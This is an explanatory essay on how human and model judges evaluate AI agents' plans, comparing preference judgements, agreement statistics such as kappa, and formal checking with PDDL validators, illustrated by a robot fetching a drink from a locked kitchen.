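# Judging agent plans by preference: what human and model judges measure and what they miss

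## Plans, judges and the four qualities a preference could reflect

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, booking a flight or steering a robot. Many agents write a plan before they act. For example, a coding agent asked to add a feature may first list the files it will change, in order. The common way to evaluate plans is by preference judgement: without testing the plans, a person or a second language model reads two and picks the better one, or reads a single plan and scores it.

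Preference judgements are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a judge may favour a plan for different reasons. The plan may seem likely to work, leave nothing out, use few resources or merely resemble plans that have worked before. A judge who relies on resemblance may choose a plan that is bound to fail.

### Plans and trajectories

The standard definition of a plan comes from automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models. *Large Language Models for Planning*, a survey by Cao, Men and colleagues (2025), describes a planning problem by five things: the possible states of the environment, the agent's available actions, a transition function T that gives the state following each action, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions (a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁) that leads from the initial state to a goal state, where each new state is sᵢ₊₁ =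 T(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Read strictly, this definition rules out bad plans, because a sequence that misses the goal is not a solution. Comparing plans requires a looser definition. Here, a plan is a sequence of steps that someone writes before acting and intends to lead from the present situation to a goal, whether or not it does.

The steps of a plan can be general or detailed. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studied plans that language models write for people answering difficult questions, and kept the steps general. For example, a plan for finding out where the first tsar was born starts with finding out who the first tsar was. The executor, meaning the person, agent or robot that carries out the plan, has to decide which page to open and what to do if the search finds nothing. One executor may therefore be able to carry out a vague step that another cannot.

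A trajectory is the record of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations during a run, and it can differ greatly from the plan the agent wrote beforehand. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then act on them in a general-purpose loop that chooses one action at a time. A rule-based program checked whether the trajectory contained the declared steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix, one model passed this check in only 12% of runs. The highest rate was 68%, for another model working on simulated websites. The models followed longer plans less often. In a simulated household, Qwen3.6-35B kept the order in 36.5% of runs when the plan had four or five steps, and in 9.5% when it had six or seven.

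Matching steps to actions by rule is imprecise, and an agent may have good reason to depart from its plan, so these figures are not counts of mistakes. They do mean that judging a plan is different from judging what the agent will do. Some of the 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* still treated the plan as a faithful stand-in for the agent's work, and inferred the quality of the output from how good the plan had seemed.

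### Who judges plans, and what for

Companies and researchers who build language models create much of the demand for judgements. In the usual protocol, as Balepur and colleagues describe it, a user sees two responses and picks one. These choices are used to rank models on public leaderboards and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's choices to train a reward model that can score any output, then tune the language model towards outputs that score well. If people favour plans that merely look right, this tuning will make the model better at making its plans look right.

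An agent may also need a judge while it works. In the "search" mode that Oota and colleagues tested, the agent writes several candidate plans and executes each separately, and a model judge selects the most promising trajectory. This is practical in a simulator, but when actions have lasting effects, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, a judge has to choose among the plans before any of them runs.

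The user may also have to approve a plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes how this works in plan mode. The agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions the software blocks edits until the user approves it. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry on, approve it but check each edit, send it back with comments, or rewrite it in a text editor.

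People vary in how carefully they judge a plan before approving it. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six of them skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. One spent under five minutes on a plan and then reviewed the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result instead. This may be a sensible use of their time, but approval given this way means only that nothing in the plan alarmed them, which is much weaker than a judgement that the plan would work.

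### Four qualities and a locked kitchen

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines executable and valid plans precisely enough for a computer to check. An action is applicable in a state if the rules of the task allow it there, meaning that the transition function is defined for that action in that state. A plan is executable if each action is applicable in the state produced by the earlier actions, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. A valid plan scores L\*/|π|, the length of the shortest valid plan divided by the length of the plan being scored, and any other plan scores zero.

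In everyday terms:

- **Feasibility**: the executor can carry out every step in the situation in which that step comes up.
- **Completeness**: carrying out all the steps achieves the whole goal, including constraints such as a budget or a deadline.
- **Efficiency**: the plan reaches the goal at low cost in steps, time or money.
- **Plausibility**: the plan looks to the judge like one that would work.

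Cao and colleagues make similar distinctions in their catalogue of metrics, which lists conformity with everyday human expectations separately from cost and from whether the agent can perform the actions. Plausibility depends on the reader, whereas feasibility, completeness and efficiency depend on the plan, the task and the executor.

A small example shows how the four qualities differ. A robot in a meeting room has to bring a drink there from the kitchen. The kitchen is locked, and the key is at reception.

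| Plan | Steps | Feasible? | Complete? | Score L\*/\|π\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Walk to the kitchen; enter; take a drink; carry it to the meeting room; put it on the table | No, the robot cannot enter | Only if the door were open | 0 |
| B | Walk to reception; take the key; walk to the kitchen; unlock the door; enter; take a drink; carry it to the meeting room; put it on the table | Yes | Yes | 8/8 = 1 |
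| C | Plan B, with a walk to the copy room and back after taking the key | Yes | Yes | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| D | Plan B, ending once the robot has taken the drink | Yes | No | 0 |

Plan A is the shortest of the four, at five steps, but it fails. Length therefore indicates efficiency only among plans that reach the goal. Plan D fails for a different reason. The robot can perform every step, but it ends up in the kitchen holding a drink, without having reached the goal.

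If the judge does not know that the door is locked, Plan A looks like the obvious way to fetch a drink and the trip to reception in Plan B looks odd, so the judge picks Plan A. Once the same judge learns about the lock, the choice switches to Plan B. The first choice was sound given what the judge knew, and reading Plan A more carefully would not have helped.

Software plans can also fail because of constraints that reviewers don't know about. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described an agent's plan that relied on a connection which a network constraint made impossible. The constraint was recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints exist only "in someone's head", so neither the agent nor a reviewer could find them in the code. Plausible plans may mislead people in everyday tasks too. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and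 Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with agents on tasks such as booking flights, and suggest that plausible plans led users to trust the agent when it was wrong. Those agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which has long since been overtaken, so it is unclear how often this would happen now.

Task success, meaning whether the executor achieved the goal when carrying out the plan, depends on the executor as well as the plan. Cao and colleagues distinguish open-loop planning, which fixes the whole sequence at the start, from closed-loop planning, which chooses each action based on what has happened so far. A closed-loop robot given Plan A may find the door locked, get the key from reception and still deliver the drink. A clumsy robot may drop the glass while carrying out Plan B. Task success is often the best evidence available about a plan, but a single run does not prove the plan feasible or faulty.

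A single choice also does not show why the judge made it. A judge who prefers Plan B to Plan C may have noticed the pointless walk, or may just like shorter texts. If the same judge had compared Plan A with Plan B, preferring the shorter text would have led to the wrong plan.

### Forms of judgement

In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two plans for the same task and picks one. Balepur and colleagues showed users a question with two plans in random order and asked them to choose the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or mark a tie. GPT-4o did the same task as a model judge, meaning a language model prompted to compare or score plans. It saw every pair in both orders, and a plan counted as preferred only if GPT-4o picked it both times. The weakness of this format is that it only measures how plans compare with each other. When both plans fail, as Plan A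 and Plan D do, a judge can only prefer one or declare a tie.

An overall rating gives one plan a single number. Reward models work this way, and comparing two ratings gives a choice between two plans. Ratings can in principle also show that both plans are bad, provided the judge uses the scale consistently from one plan to the next.

A rubric splits the number into separate criteria. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) uses a rubric with seven criteria. A model judge scores each one between 0 and 1 by comparing the plan with a reference plan. A weighted sum then gives a total out of 100, with 70 points for effectiveness and 30 for efficiency. Ten of the efficiency points depend on the plan not duplicating work. A developer can see from the separate scores where a plan is weak, but the total can hide this because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another.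 A plan with no points for effectiveness and full marks for efficiency would still get 30, whereas the formal score in the kitchen table gives zero to any plan that misses the goal.

A criterion's name also doesn't settle what it measures. The feasibility scale in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) reserves its top score, 5, for a plan that is coherent, precise and strongly justified, with tools and parameters sufficient "in principle" in the given context. A plan that is "plausible and directly addresses the sub-goal" gets a 3. If Plan A carefully specified the route, the shelf and the drink, and nothing in the context mentioned a lock, a conscientious judge could give it a 5. The results would then list a measure of plausibility as feasibility.

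Judges also differ in what they see. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, use separate model judges for separate questions. One assesses the quality of the plan, another checks the trajectory to see whether the agent followed the plan, and another looks for wasted effort across the whole trajectory. They point out that an agent may exactly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem, or may reach the goal inefficiently. Oota and colleagues separated the questions further by showing their judge of plan quality only the goal and the plan.

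A judge who sees the trajectory learns that the door was locked, and so no longer favors Plan A out of ignorance. But the judge also learns the outcome and may rate the plan by it, crediting Plan A with a success that came from the robot's improvisation. No trajectory exists before the agent acts, so a user who must approve a plan in advance has only the plan to go on.

### Agreement and validity

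The usual way to test a judge is to measure its agreement with another judge, which is how often the two give the same verdict. A developer who wants to replace human reviewers with a model typically reports the model's agreement with people.

Two reviewers can agree on some plans by chance. Felder and colleagues cite a coding agent called HULA, which may not start coding until an engineer has approved its plan. In deployment, engineers approved 82% of the plans. If two reviewers each approved 82% of plans at random, without reading them, both would approve about 67% of plans (0.82 × 0.82) and both would reject about 3% (0.18 × 0.18), so they would agree on about 70%.

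Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. As *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance. Suppose a person and a model judge review the same 100 plans:

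| | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person approves** | 72 | 10 |
| **Person rejects** | 10 | 8 |

The two judges agree on 72 + 8 = 80 plans, so Pₒ = 0.80. Each approves 82 of the 100, so Pₑ = 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.705. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705), or about 0.32. Their 80 per cent agreement is therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

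Researchers rely heavily on kappa, which is useful but doesn't show whether the judges are right. *Judge's Verdict*, for example, counts a language model as a human-like judge of answers if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

Two judges can agree perfectly and both be wrong every time. In the kitchen example, suppose they compare 20 pairs of plans, each with one plan that sends the robot straight to the kitchen and one that has it fetch the key. The direct plan is listed first in ten pairs and second in the other ten. Neither judge knows about the lock, so both wrongly choose the direct plan in every pair. Observed agreement is 1. Each judge picks the first-listed plan half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1.

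A third judge, the caretaker, knows that the kitchen is locked and picks the key-fetching plan every time. The caretaker's kappa with either of the others is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1, the lowest possible value. Selecting judges by agreement would exclude the only one who is right, and a majority vote would overrule the caretaker on every pair.

The two uninformed judges lack validity. A judgement is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that is merely consistent to a thermometer stuck on one reading. It proposes testing whether a verdict changes when an edit alters the quality being judged, and stays the same when an edit doesn't. For example, rewording Plan B should not change a judgement of its feasibility, but deleting "unlock the door" should. Chen and colleagues tested seven model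 judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. These figures may not carry over to plans, but they show that consistent judges can still miss most of the changes that matter.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans the developer asks. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one model judge rate 1,600 summaries of news articles that a panel of experts and a panel of crowdworkers had both rated. The model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Any one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The two panels had followed somewhat different procedures, and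 the comparison does not show which was right. Still, the same model would look well validated or useless depending on which panel its developer had used. A developer testing a judge of plans would similarly have to choose between the caretaker and the visitors.

Whether a measure is valid depends on its purpose. The visitors' choices may be an excellent measure of which plans visitors like, and for some purposes that is what an evaluator needs to know. The dispute over how to evaluate plans is largely about which purpose should count, and there are three positions. The first is to trust preferences, on the grounds that the people a plan is for can best tell whether it serves them, and that their choices can be collected for almost any task. The second is to check plans with a validator (a program that tests each step against a formal description of the task) or a trial run, because a plan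 that requires going through a locked door will fail even if judges prefer it. The third is to score each quality separately, so that a polished or short plan isn't mistaken for a feasible one and a developer can see which quality is missing.

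## The case for judging plans by preference

A plan is meant to serve someone's goal, so the person with the goal, or a judge who can stand in for that person, should say which of two plans serves it better. Supporters of judging plans by preference can accept that these judges make mistakes, but they argue that for many goals, any other measure either leaves out what the person wanted or relies on a human judgement made earlier.

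### Goals that a program cannot test

Many everyday goals have no definition that a program could check. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that lets a robot act on requests in ordinary language. In one example, a person who had just worked out asked for a drink and a snack to recover, and the robot chose water and an apple. To test this automatically, a developer would have to list the acceptable snacks beforehand, and deciding whether crisps belong on the list is itself a judgement about what the person wants.

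People also know constraints that they never wrote down. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that a constraint can exist only in someone's head. That person is often the user. In *GroupTravelBench*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents plan trips for groups of up to six simulated travellers, each with a private table of likes, dislikes and limits. The agents had to find these out by asking questions in a group chat. The best of nine models recovered 64% of the preferences, and no other model recovered more than 31%. The simulated travellers were designed to volunteer very little, so real ones might tell an agent more. Still, a program that checks the plan against the agent's notes can't test a preference missing from the notes, whereas a traveller who refuses to eat hotpot will notice a hotpot restaurant in the plan.

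For a holiday or a meeting, the user's satisfaction is also part of the goal. An itinerary can have open museums, trains that connect and a correct total, and still leave the traveller miserable. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on travel requests that changed over several turns. The strongest model, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, produced plans that met about 90% of the explicit requirements, but language models playing the traveller rated the experience 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fatigue was a problem in 97% of the valid plans. That rate may be so high partly because the simulated travellers were strict, but even so, no timetable or map shows how tired a particular person will be.

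Finally, judging a plan takes far less time and effort than carrying it out. The only way to test a holiday plan fully is to take the holiday, and nobody can take two holidays in the same week to compare them. Even in a kitchen, testing a plan means setting up the room, running the robot and watching it, whereas judging the plan means reading a short list of steps.

### From executability checks to human raters

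Researchers ran into these difficulties as soon as they asked language models for household plans. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) collected plans for 88 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home where an agent can perform 42 basic actions. A program checked whether each plan was executable, which meant that the program recognised every action and object and that the conditions for each action held when the agent reached it. For example, the fridge has to be open before the agent can take out the milk.

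This measures feasibility, but a feasible plan, such as wandering around the house, may not complete the task. Huang and colleagues therefore also wanted to measure correctness, but they found no practical gold standard for it. One option was to compare the final state of the house with the state that a human-written plan would produce. That requires a fixed starting state, which doesn't suit open-ended tasks. Another was to compare the steps with those of a human-written plan, but people solve the same task in different ways. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1, two human-written plans for the same task never scored above 0.489. For their main results, the researchers asked ten people to judge, yes or no, whether the steps would complete each task.

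| Plans | Executable | Correct, according to raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as first written | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3, after translation | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Written by people | 100% | 70.05% |

Translation here means replacing each step, as the model produces it, with the closest action that the simulator allows. It made GPT-3's plans about nine times as likely to run but lowered their correctness by nearly 12 percentage points.

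A supporter of preference judgements can point out that many steps failed because of their wording. The simulator accepts "switch on TV" but rejects "open TV", for instance, though a person would understand either. The low executability score therefore partly measures how well GPT-3 matched the simulator's vocabulary. Some of the loss in correctness also came from the simulator lacking actions that certain tasks need.

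The same experiment gives reasons to be cautious about the raters. Smaller models often left out obvious steps or just reworded the task. For example, one plan for going to sleep was "Go to bed". Raters sometimes accepted such plans because they overlooked the missing steps too. They also rated GPT-3's untranslated plans about 8 points higher than plans written by people. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 planned better, because the gap is not much larger than the standard errors of the two averages (6.4 and 5.4 points) and the people wrote their plans in a restrictive graphical interface.

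SayCan measured the plan separately from its execution. At each step, a language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the request, and the system multiplies that estimate by the robot's estimated chance of performing the skill successfully in its current situation. The robot performs the skill with the highest product, and the process repeats. The plan is the sequence of skills chosen this way, rather than a list written in advance. Three human raters judged whether that sequence could achieve the instruction, and the plan counted as a success if at least two said it could. Three raters also watched the robot and judged, by the same majority rule, whether it had done what the person asked.

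When Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, planning succeeded 84% of the time and execution 74%. In a real office kitchen, the rates were 81% and 60%. The gap was widest when they added skills for using drawers: on 21 requests, planning succeeded 100% of the time and execution 33%. They attribute the failures to the controller that moves the arm. Judging only by results would have made two thirds of those plans look bad, even though they might have worked with better control of the arm. A developer deciding whether to improve the planner or the arm needs to judge plans separately from their execution.

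However, the raters assumed that the robot could perform the skills when they approved a plan. A plan that this robot completes one time in three is not very feasible for it, even if the steps are sensible. The planning rate is better understood as a measure of whether the steps would achieve the goal if each of them worked, which is close to completeness. The execution rate also depends on human judgement, since people watched each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded.

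An executability check can become less useful for comparing planners when a planner searches for plans that pass it, as *Parsel* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows. The Parsel framework has a language model break a task into small functions, writes several versions of each function and searches for a combination that passes a test. For the VirtualHome tasks, the test was executability. With eight programs per task, Parsel found an executable plan for all 88 tasks and the earlier method found one for 86, so the check could hardly distinguish them. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues call the check "less insightful" than human evaluation, because it is a poor indication of whether a plan is likely to complete the task.

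Twenty people each made five rankings of the plans that did run, ordering them by how accurately they accomplished the task. They ranked the Parsel plan above one from the earlier approach in 69% of comparisons, so people can see differences among plans that all run. The survey can't show that these rankings were correct, because it had no independent measure of which plans completed the task. In a second survey, people also found the Parsel plans easier to understand, so clarity may have influenced the accuracy rankings. Adding headings that showed a plan's structure made no notable difference, which suggests that layout alone did not explain the preference.

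### How closely models track people

Human ratings are cheap compared with running a robot, but collecting them is still slow and expensive for a developer who wants to compare thousands of plans. Many researchers therefore use a model judge and test it on a smaller sample. Three 2026 studies of travel planning report encouraging figures, though the figures measure different things.

The highest comes from Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*. Three people and GPT-4o rated 100 itineraries from 1 to 5 on how well they suited a described traveller. The average weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the people was 0.8151. Weighted kappa works like the kappa described earlier, but treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. With linear weights, it is

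κ_w = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average gap in points between the two judges' ratings of the same itinerary, and Dₑ is the average gap to expect by chance, given how often each judge uses each rating.

The researchers designed the 100 itineraries to vary in how personal they were, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. Suppose a person's and a model's ratings differ by 0.3 points on average. If both judges spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the gap expected by chance is 1.6 points, and κ_w = 1 − 0.3/1.6, or about 0.81. If all the itineraries are reasonably good and both judges give half of them a 3 and the other half a 4, the chance gap is only 0.5 points, and the same 0.3-point difference gives κ_w = 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.40.

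Human and model judges should also agree when the difference between two plans is obvious. If a traveller loves painting, almost any reader can tell an itinerary full of galleries from a generic one. The study shows that GPT-4o can tell them apart much as people do. Choosing between two competent itineraries that both include galleries is harder, and users usually face that choice when one planner has written both.

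The ratings also covered only personalization. The prompt for GPT-4o excluded travel dates, budget and logistics, which other parts of the evaluation covered. The prompt's worked example gives the top rating to an itinerary dated March 2023 for a traveller who asked for March 2022. That rating follows the instructions, so a high score implies little about whether the trip can go ahead. When Nimasha and colleagues removed the rule-based evaluator from their planner, the share of plans that met every constraint fell from 52% to 30%, while the personalization score fell only from 87% to 79%.

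*GroupTravelBench* compared judges on plans that working agents produced, rather than on plans designed to differ. Three people and a model judge scored 100 trajectories, 25 from each of four agents, on five criteria from 1 to 5. The model's scores differed from an individual person's by 0.77 points on average. The figure given for people, 0.62, uses a more lenient comparison, the average distance between each person's score and the median of the three, so it doesn't show that the model is slightly worse than a human rater.

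When three people rate a plan, the average gap between two people's scores is twice the scores' average distance from their median. If the three scores are a, b and c, from lowest to highest, their distances from the median b add up to c − a. The gaps between the three pairs of people add up to (b − a) + (c − b) + (c − a), or 2(c − a). Here the average distance from the median is 0.62 points, so the average gap between two people is about 1.24. On average, the model was closer to the people than they were to one another. Its average error was also close to 0.62, the lowest any judge could achieve, because no score has a smaller total distance from three ratings than their median.

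This is better evidence for model judges than the published comparison suggests, but it also shows how little the people agreed. Two judges who picked each of the five scores at random with equal probability would differ by 1.6 points on average, not far above 1.24. A model can match the average of several people's scores well and still poorly predict what any one of them wants. Four of the five criteria concern the agent's conduct, such as how it asked questions and handled conflicts. Only one concerns the plan itself, namely whether the days are comfortably paced, with time for meals and rest. Cheng and colleagues report the error only as an average over all five criteria, so the model's accuracy on plans alone is unknown.

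*Trip+* compares four model judges with each other, one each from the Qwen, Gemini, GPT and Claude families. The judges scored the plans from the traveller's point of view. Chen and colleagues averaged each judge's scores for each of the 18 planning models and compared the resulting rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.652, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was harder to reach because the planning models' final scores all fell between 0.476 and 0.518, but easier because each average covers many plans, so a judge's errors on individual plans can cancel out. The result supports using such judges to compare planning models, but doesn't show that they would agree on which of two plans a traveller should take.

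Agreement among language models does not show that they agree with people, since the models may share the same blind spots. For the human check in *Trip+*, people read the judges' scores and explanations for 50 itineraries and found that 93.0% of the scores and explanations were consistent with the itinerary and the scoring guide. In one of the errors, a judge gave a low score for an "early start" at 09:02. Accepting a stated reason is easier than arriving at the same score independently.

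### When a judge's agreement is enough

The main objection to this evidence is that it shows that judges agree with each other, not that the plans they prefer succeed. In the locked-kitchen example, the two visitors agreed perfectly and chose the wrong plan every time. A model and three people could likewise agree with a kappa of 0.8 and still prefer the wrong plans.

The objection has much less force for matters of taste. If a traveller would rather spend the afternoon in a gallery than on a beach, that preference determines which is better for them, and a judge who reliably predicts it is measuring the right thing. But in all three travel studies, the human raters and model judges assessed plans for someone else, who existed only as a written profile or a simulated user. The studies therefore test how well a model can replace an outside reader, whereas the argument from satisfaction relies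 on the user's authority over their own preferences.

Travellers are the judges of their own comfort, but they only know for certain afterwards whether a day was too tiring. When they choose a plan before the trip, they are making a forecast, and even someone who knows their own stamina can underestimate how tiring three museums and a late train will be. The traveller's forecast may well be the best available, and for a holiday it is often good enough to act on. To test a model's forecast, researchers would need to ask real travellers after their trips. Nimasha and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their scores and user satisfaction "remains to be established", and Chen and colleagues call testing with people a crucial next step.

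If a plan is meant to help its user with a task, such as answering a difficult question, liking the plan is not the goal. Balepur and colleagues built an interface called Planorama to record both how people performed with a plan and which plan they preferred.

Agreement between judges is not enough when a plan's success depends on facts such as whether the flight runs on the chosen date, the hotel has a room, the museum is open and the total stays within the budget. People and a model can all like a hotel that has closed. In *GroupTravelBench*, the agent with the highest score from the model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 92.3 out of 100, but only 8% of its plans passed all nine checks of whether the trip was physically possible. The judge had not overlooked these faults, because it was instructed to leave times and exact figures to the rule-based checks. Those checks were also strict. The most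 common fault was a missing local journey between two stops, which a traveller could often fix by taking a taxi. A night without a hotel booking is harder to fix, and liking the rest of the itinerary does not make up for it.

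## The case for checking plans by rule or by execution

On the second view of evaluation, whether a plan works is a fact, so evaluators should check it instead of asking for opinions. A validator checks a plan without running it, using exact rules for what each action needs and what it changes. Evaluators can also run the plan, in a simulator or in the real world, and see whether it works.

### How a validator works

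A validator needs the rules in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has three parts (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*). The domain lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the available actions, each with its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects (what it makes true or false). The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start, and the goal is a condition that must hold at the end.

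A PDDL rule for entering the locked kitchen could look like this:

```
(:action enter-kitchen
  :precondition (and (robot-at kitchen-door) (unlocked kitchen))
  :effect (and (robot-at kitchen) (not (robot-at kitchen-door))))
```

The validator in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) checks that each action is well formed, that the action's preconditions hold in the current state, and that the final state meets the goal. After each successful action, it updates the state with the action's effects. VAL, a 2004 validator that several of the studies below use, also reports the first step that fails and its unmet preconditions.

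At the start of Plan B, the robot is in the meeting room, the kitchen is locked and the key is at reception. If the robot walks to the kitchen, it gets only as far as the door.

| Step of Plan B | Preconditions, all true | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk to reception | None | Robot at reception |
| 2. Take the key | Robot and key at reception | Robot has the key |
| 3. Walk to the kitchen | None | Robot at the kitchen door, with the key |
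| 4. Unlock the door | Robot at the door, with the key | Kitchen unlocked |
| 5. Enter | Robot at the door; kitchen unlocked | Robot in the kitchen |
| 6. Take a drink | Robot in the kitchen | Robot has a drink |
| 7. Carry it to the meeting room | Robot has a drink | Robot in the meeting room, with the drink |
| 8. Put it on the table | Robot in the meeting room, with the drink | Drink on the table |

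The goal is that the drink is on the meeting-room table, so Plan B is valid.

In Plan A, the robot first walks to the kitchen door, but the kitchen is still locked. The next step, entering, requires the kitchen to be unlocked. The validator stops there and reports the unmet precondition, so Plan A is infeasible.

Plan C matches Plan B until the robot has the key. The robot then carries the key to the copy room and back to reception. This restores the state from before the detour, and the rest of the plan runs as in Plan B. Plan C is valid but takes ten steps. To call it wasteful, an evaluator also has to know that eight steps are enough. The validator can't determine this, but a planner (a program that searches for plans) can. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found the shortest plans for their benchmark by searching the reachable states in order of distance from the start.

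Plan D passes the first six checks in the table and then ends. The robot is in the kitchen holding a drink, the table is empty and the goal test fails, so Plan D is feasible but incomplete.

Plans A and D get the same verdict when plans are judged only as valid or invalid. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, therefore also measure e/|π|, where e is the number of actions that run before the first violation and |π| is the plan's length. Plan A scores 1/5, or 0.2, and Plan D scores 6/6, or 1.

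### Language models as validators

If a language model could follow the same rules, a model judge could replace the validator. Stechly and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. For each of 100 problems, they prepared five plans: a correct one, one with an action that could not be executed, one that ran but missed the goal, a random one, and one that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 had to classify each plan as valid or invalid. For each plan it classified as invalid, it also had to identify either the first failing action and its unmet preconditions or the unmet goals. VAL supplied the correct answers.

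| Kind of plan | Right verdict | Right critique |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Cannot be executed | 70 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Runs but misses the goal | 98 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Random | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 81 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

Approving a correct plan also counted as a correct critique, since there was no fault to find, so the invalid plans are more revealing. GPT-4 rejected 296 of the 345 invalid plans, which included 45 it had written itself, but it identified the actual fault in only 24 of the plans it rejected, about 8%. Scoring only its verdicts would have made it look like a fairly good validator.

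The researchers also used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but disguises the names, so an action might be called "succumb". GPT-4 approved only 3 of 100 correct plans there. VAL gives the same result with either set of names, so GPT-4 must have been relying on something other than the rules, perhaps how familiar the plans looked.

These errors mattered when GPT-4 used its own critiques to revise its plans. On Blocksworld, self-critique raised its success rate from 40% to 55%, while feedback from VAL on the first error raised it to 87%. Without critiques, asking GPT-4 the same question up to 25 times and using VAL to pick out a valid plan gave a success rate of 72%.

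GPT-4 is several generations old, and later results are much better. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own plans as a validator would. Their prompt listed every action's preconditions and effects and told the model to check the actions in order, working out each new state. The model revised its plan until it judged the plan correct or ran out of attempts, and VAL scored only the final version. Success rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on problems with three to five blocks, but only from 18.9% to 32.8% on delivery problems with up to four cities and eight packages.

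GPT-5, released in 2025, nearly matched a validator on one test. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans from PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems, were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, even on a low reasoning setting, while GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time. The models were not asked what was wrong with the invalid plans, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 would also avoid the mistakes GPT-4 made in its critiques.

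*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to verify longer ones in some domains. These include domains where no action ever makes a fact false. The guarantee does not cover planning problems in general, which is a theoretical reason to be careful about longer plans.

Models also do worse when the problem is physical. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tests reasoning about plans in physical settings, including whether steps can be executed and what they change. GPT-6 Astra, which is far newer than GPT-5, scored 43% on the multiple-choice questions. The two tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a PlanBench problem states every relevant rule. Together, the results suggest that a current model can check a plan well if it has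 the rules and works through them, which is a different task from saying which plan it prefers.

### What validators find in models' plans

Validators also show how plans fail. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a test of whether prompting methods and agent designs give language models the planning abilities their developers describe. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, 40 solvable and 10 unsolvable, each with a PDDL description that the models never saw. The tasks included moving packages, assigning patients to hospital beds and balancing server loads.

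In the offline half of the test, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task impossible before VAL checked its answer. GPT-4o did best, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) when told to reason step by step. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold, while at most 9% ran to the end and missed the goal. Of the plans that worked, 83% were as short as possible. The main weakness was therefore feasibility, which is also what a reader who doesn't track the state is most likely to misjudge.

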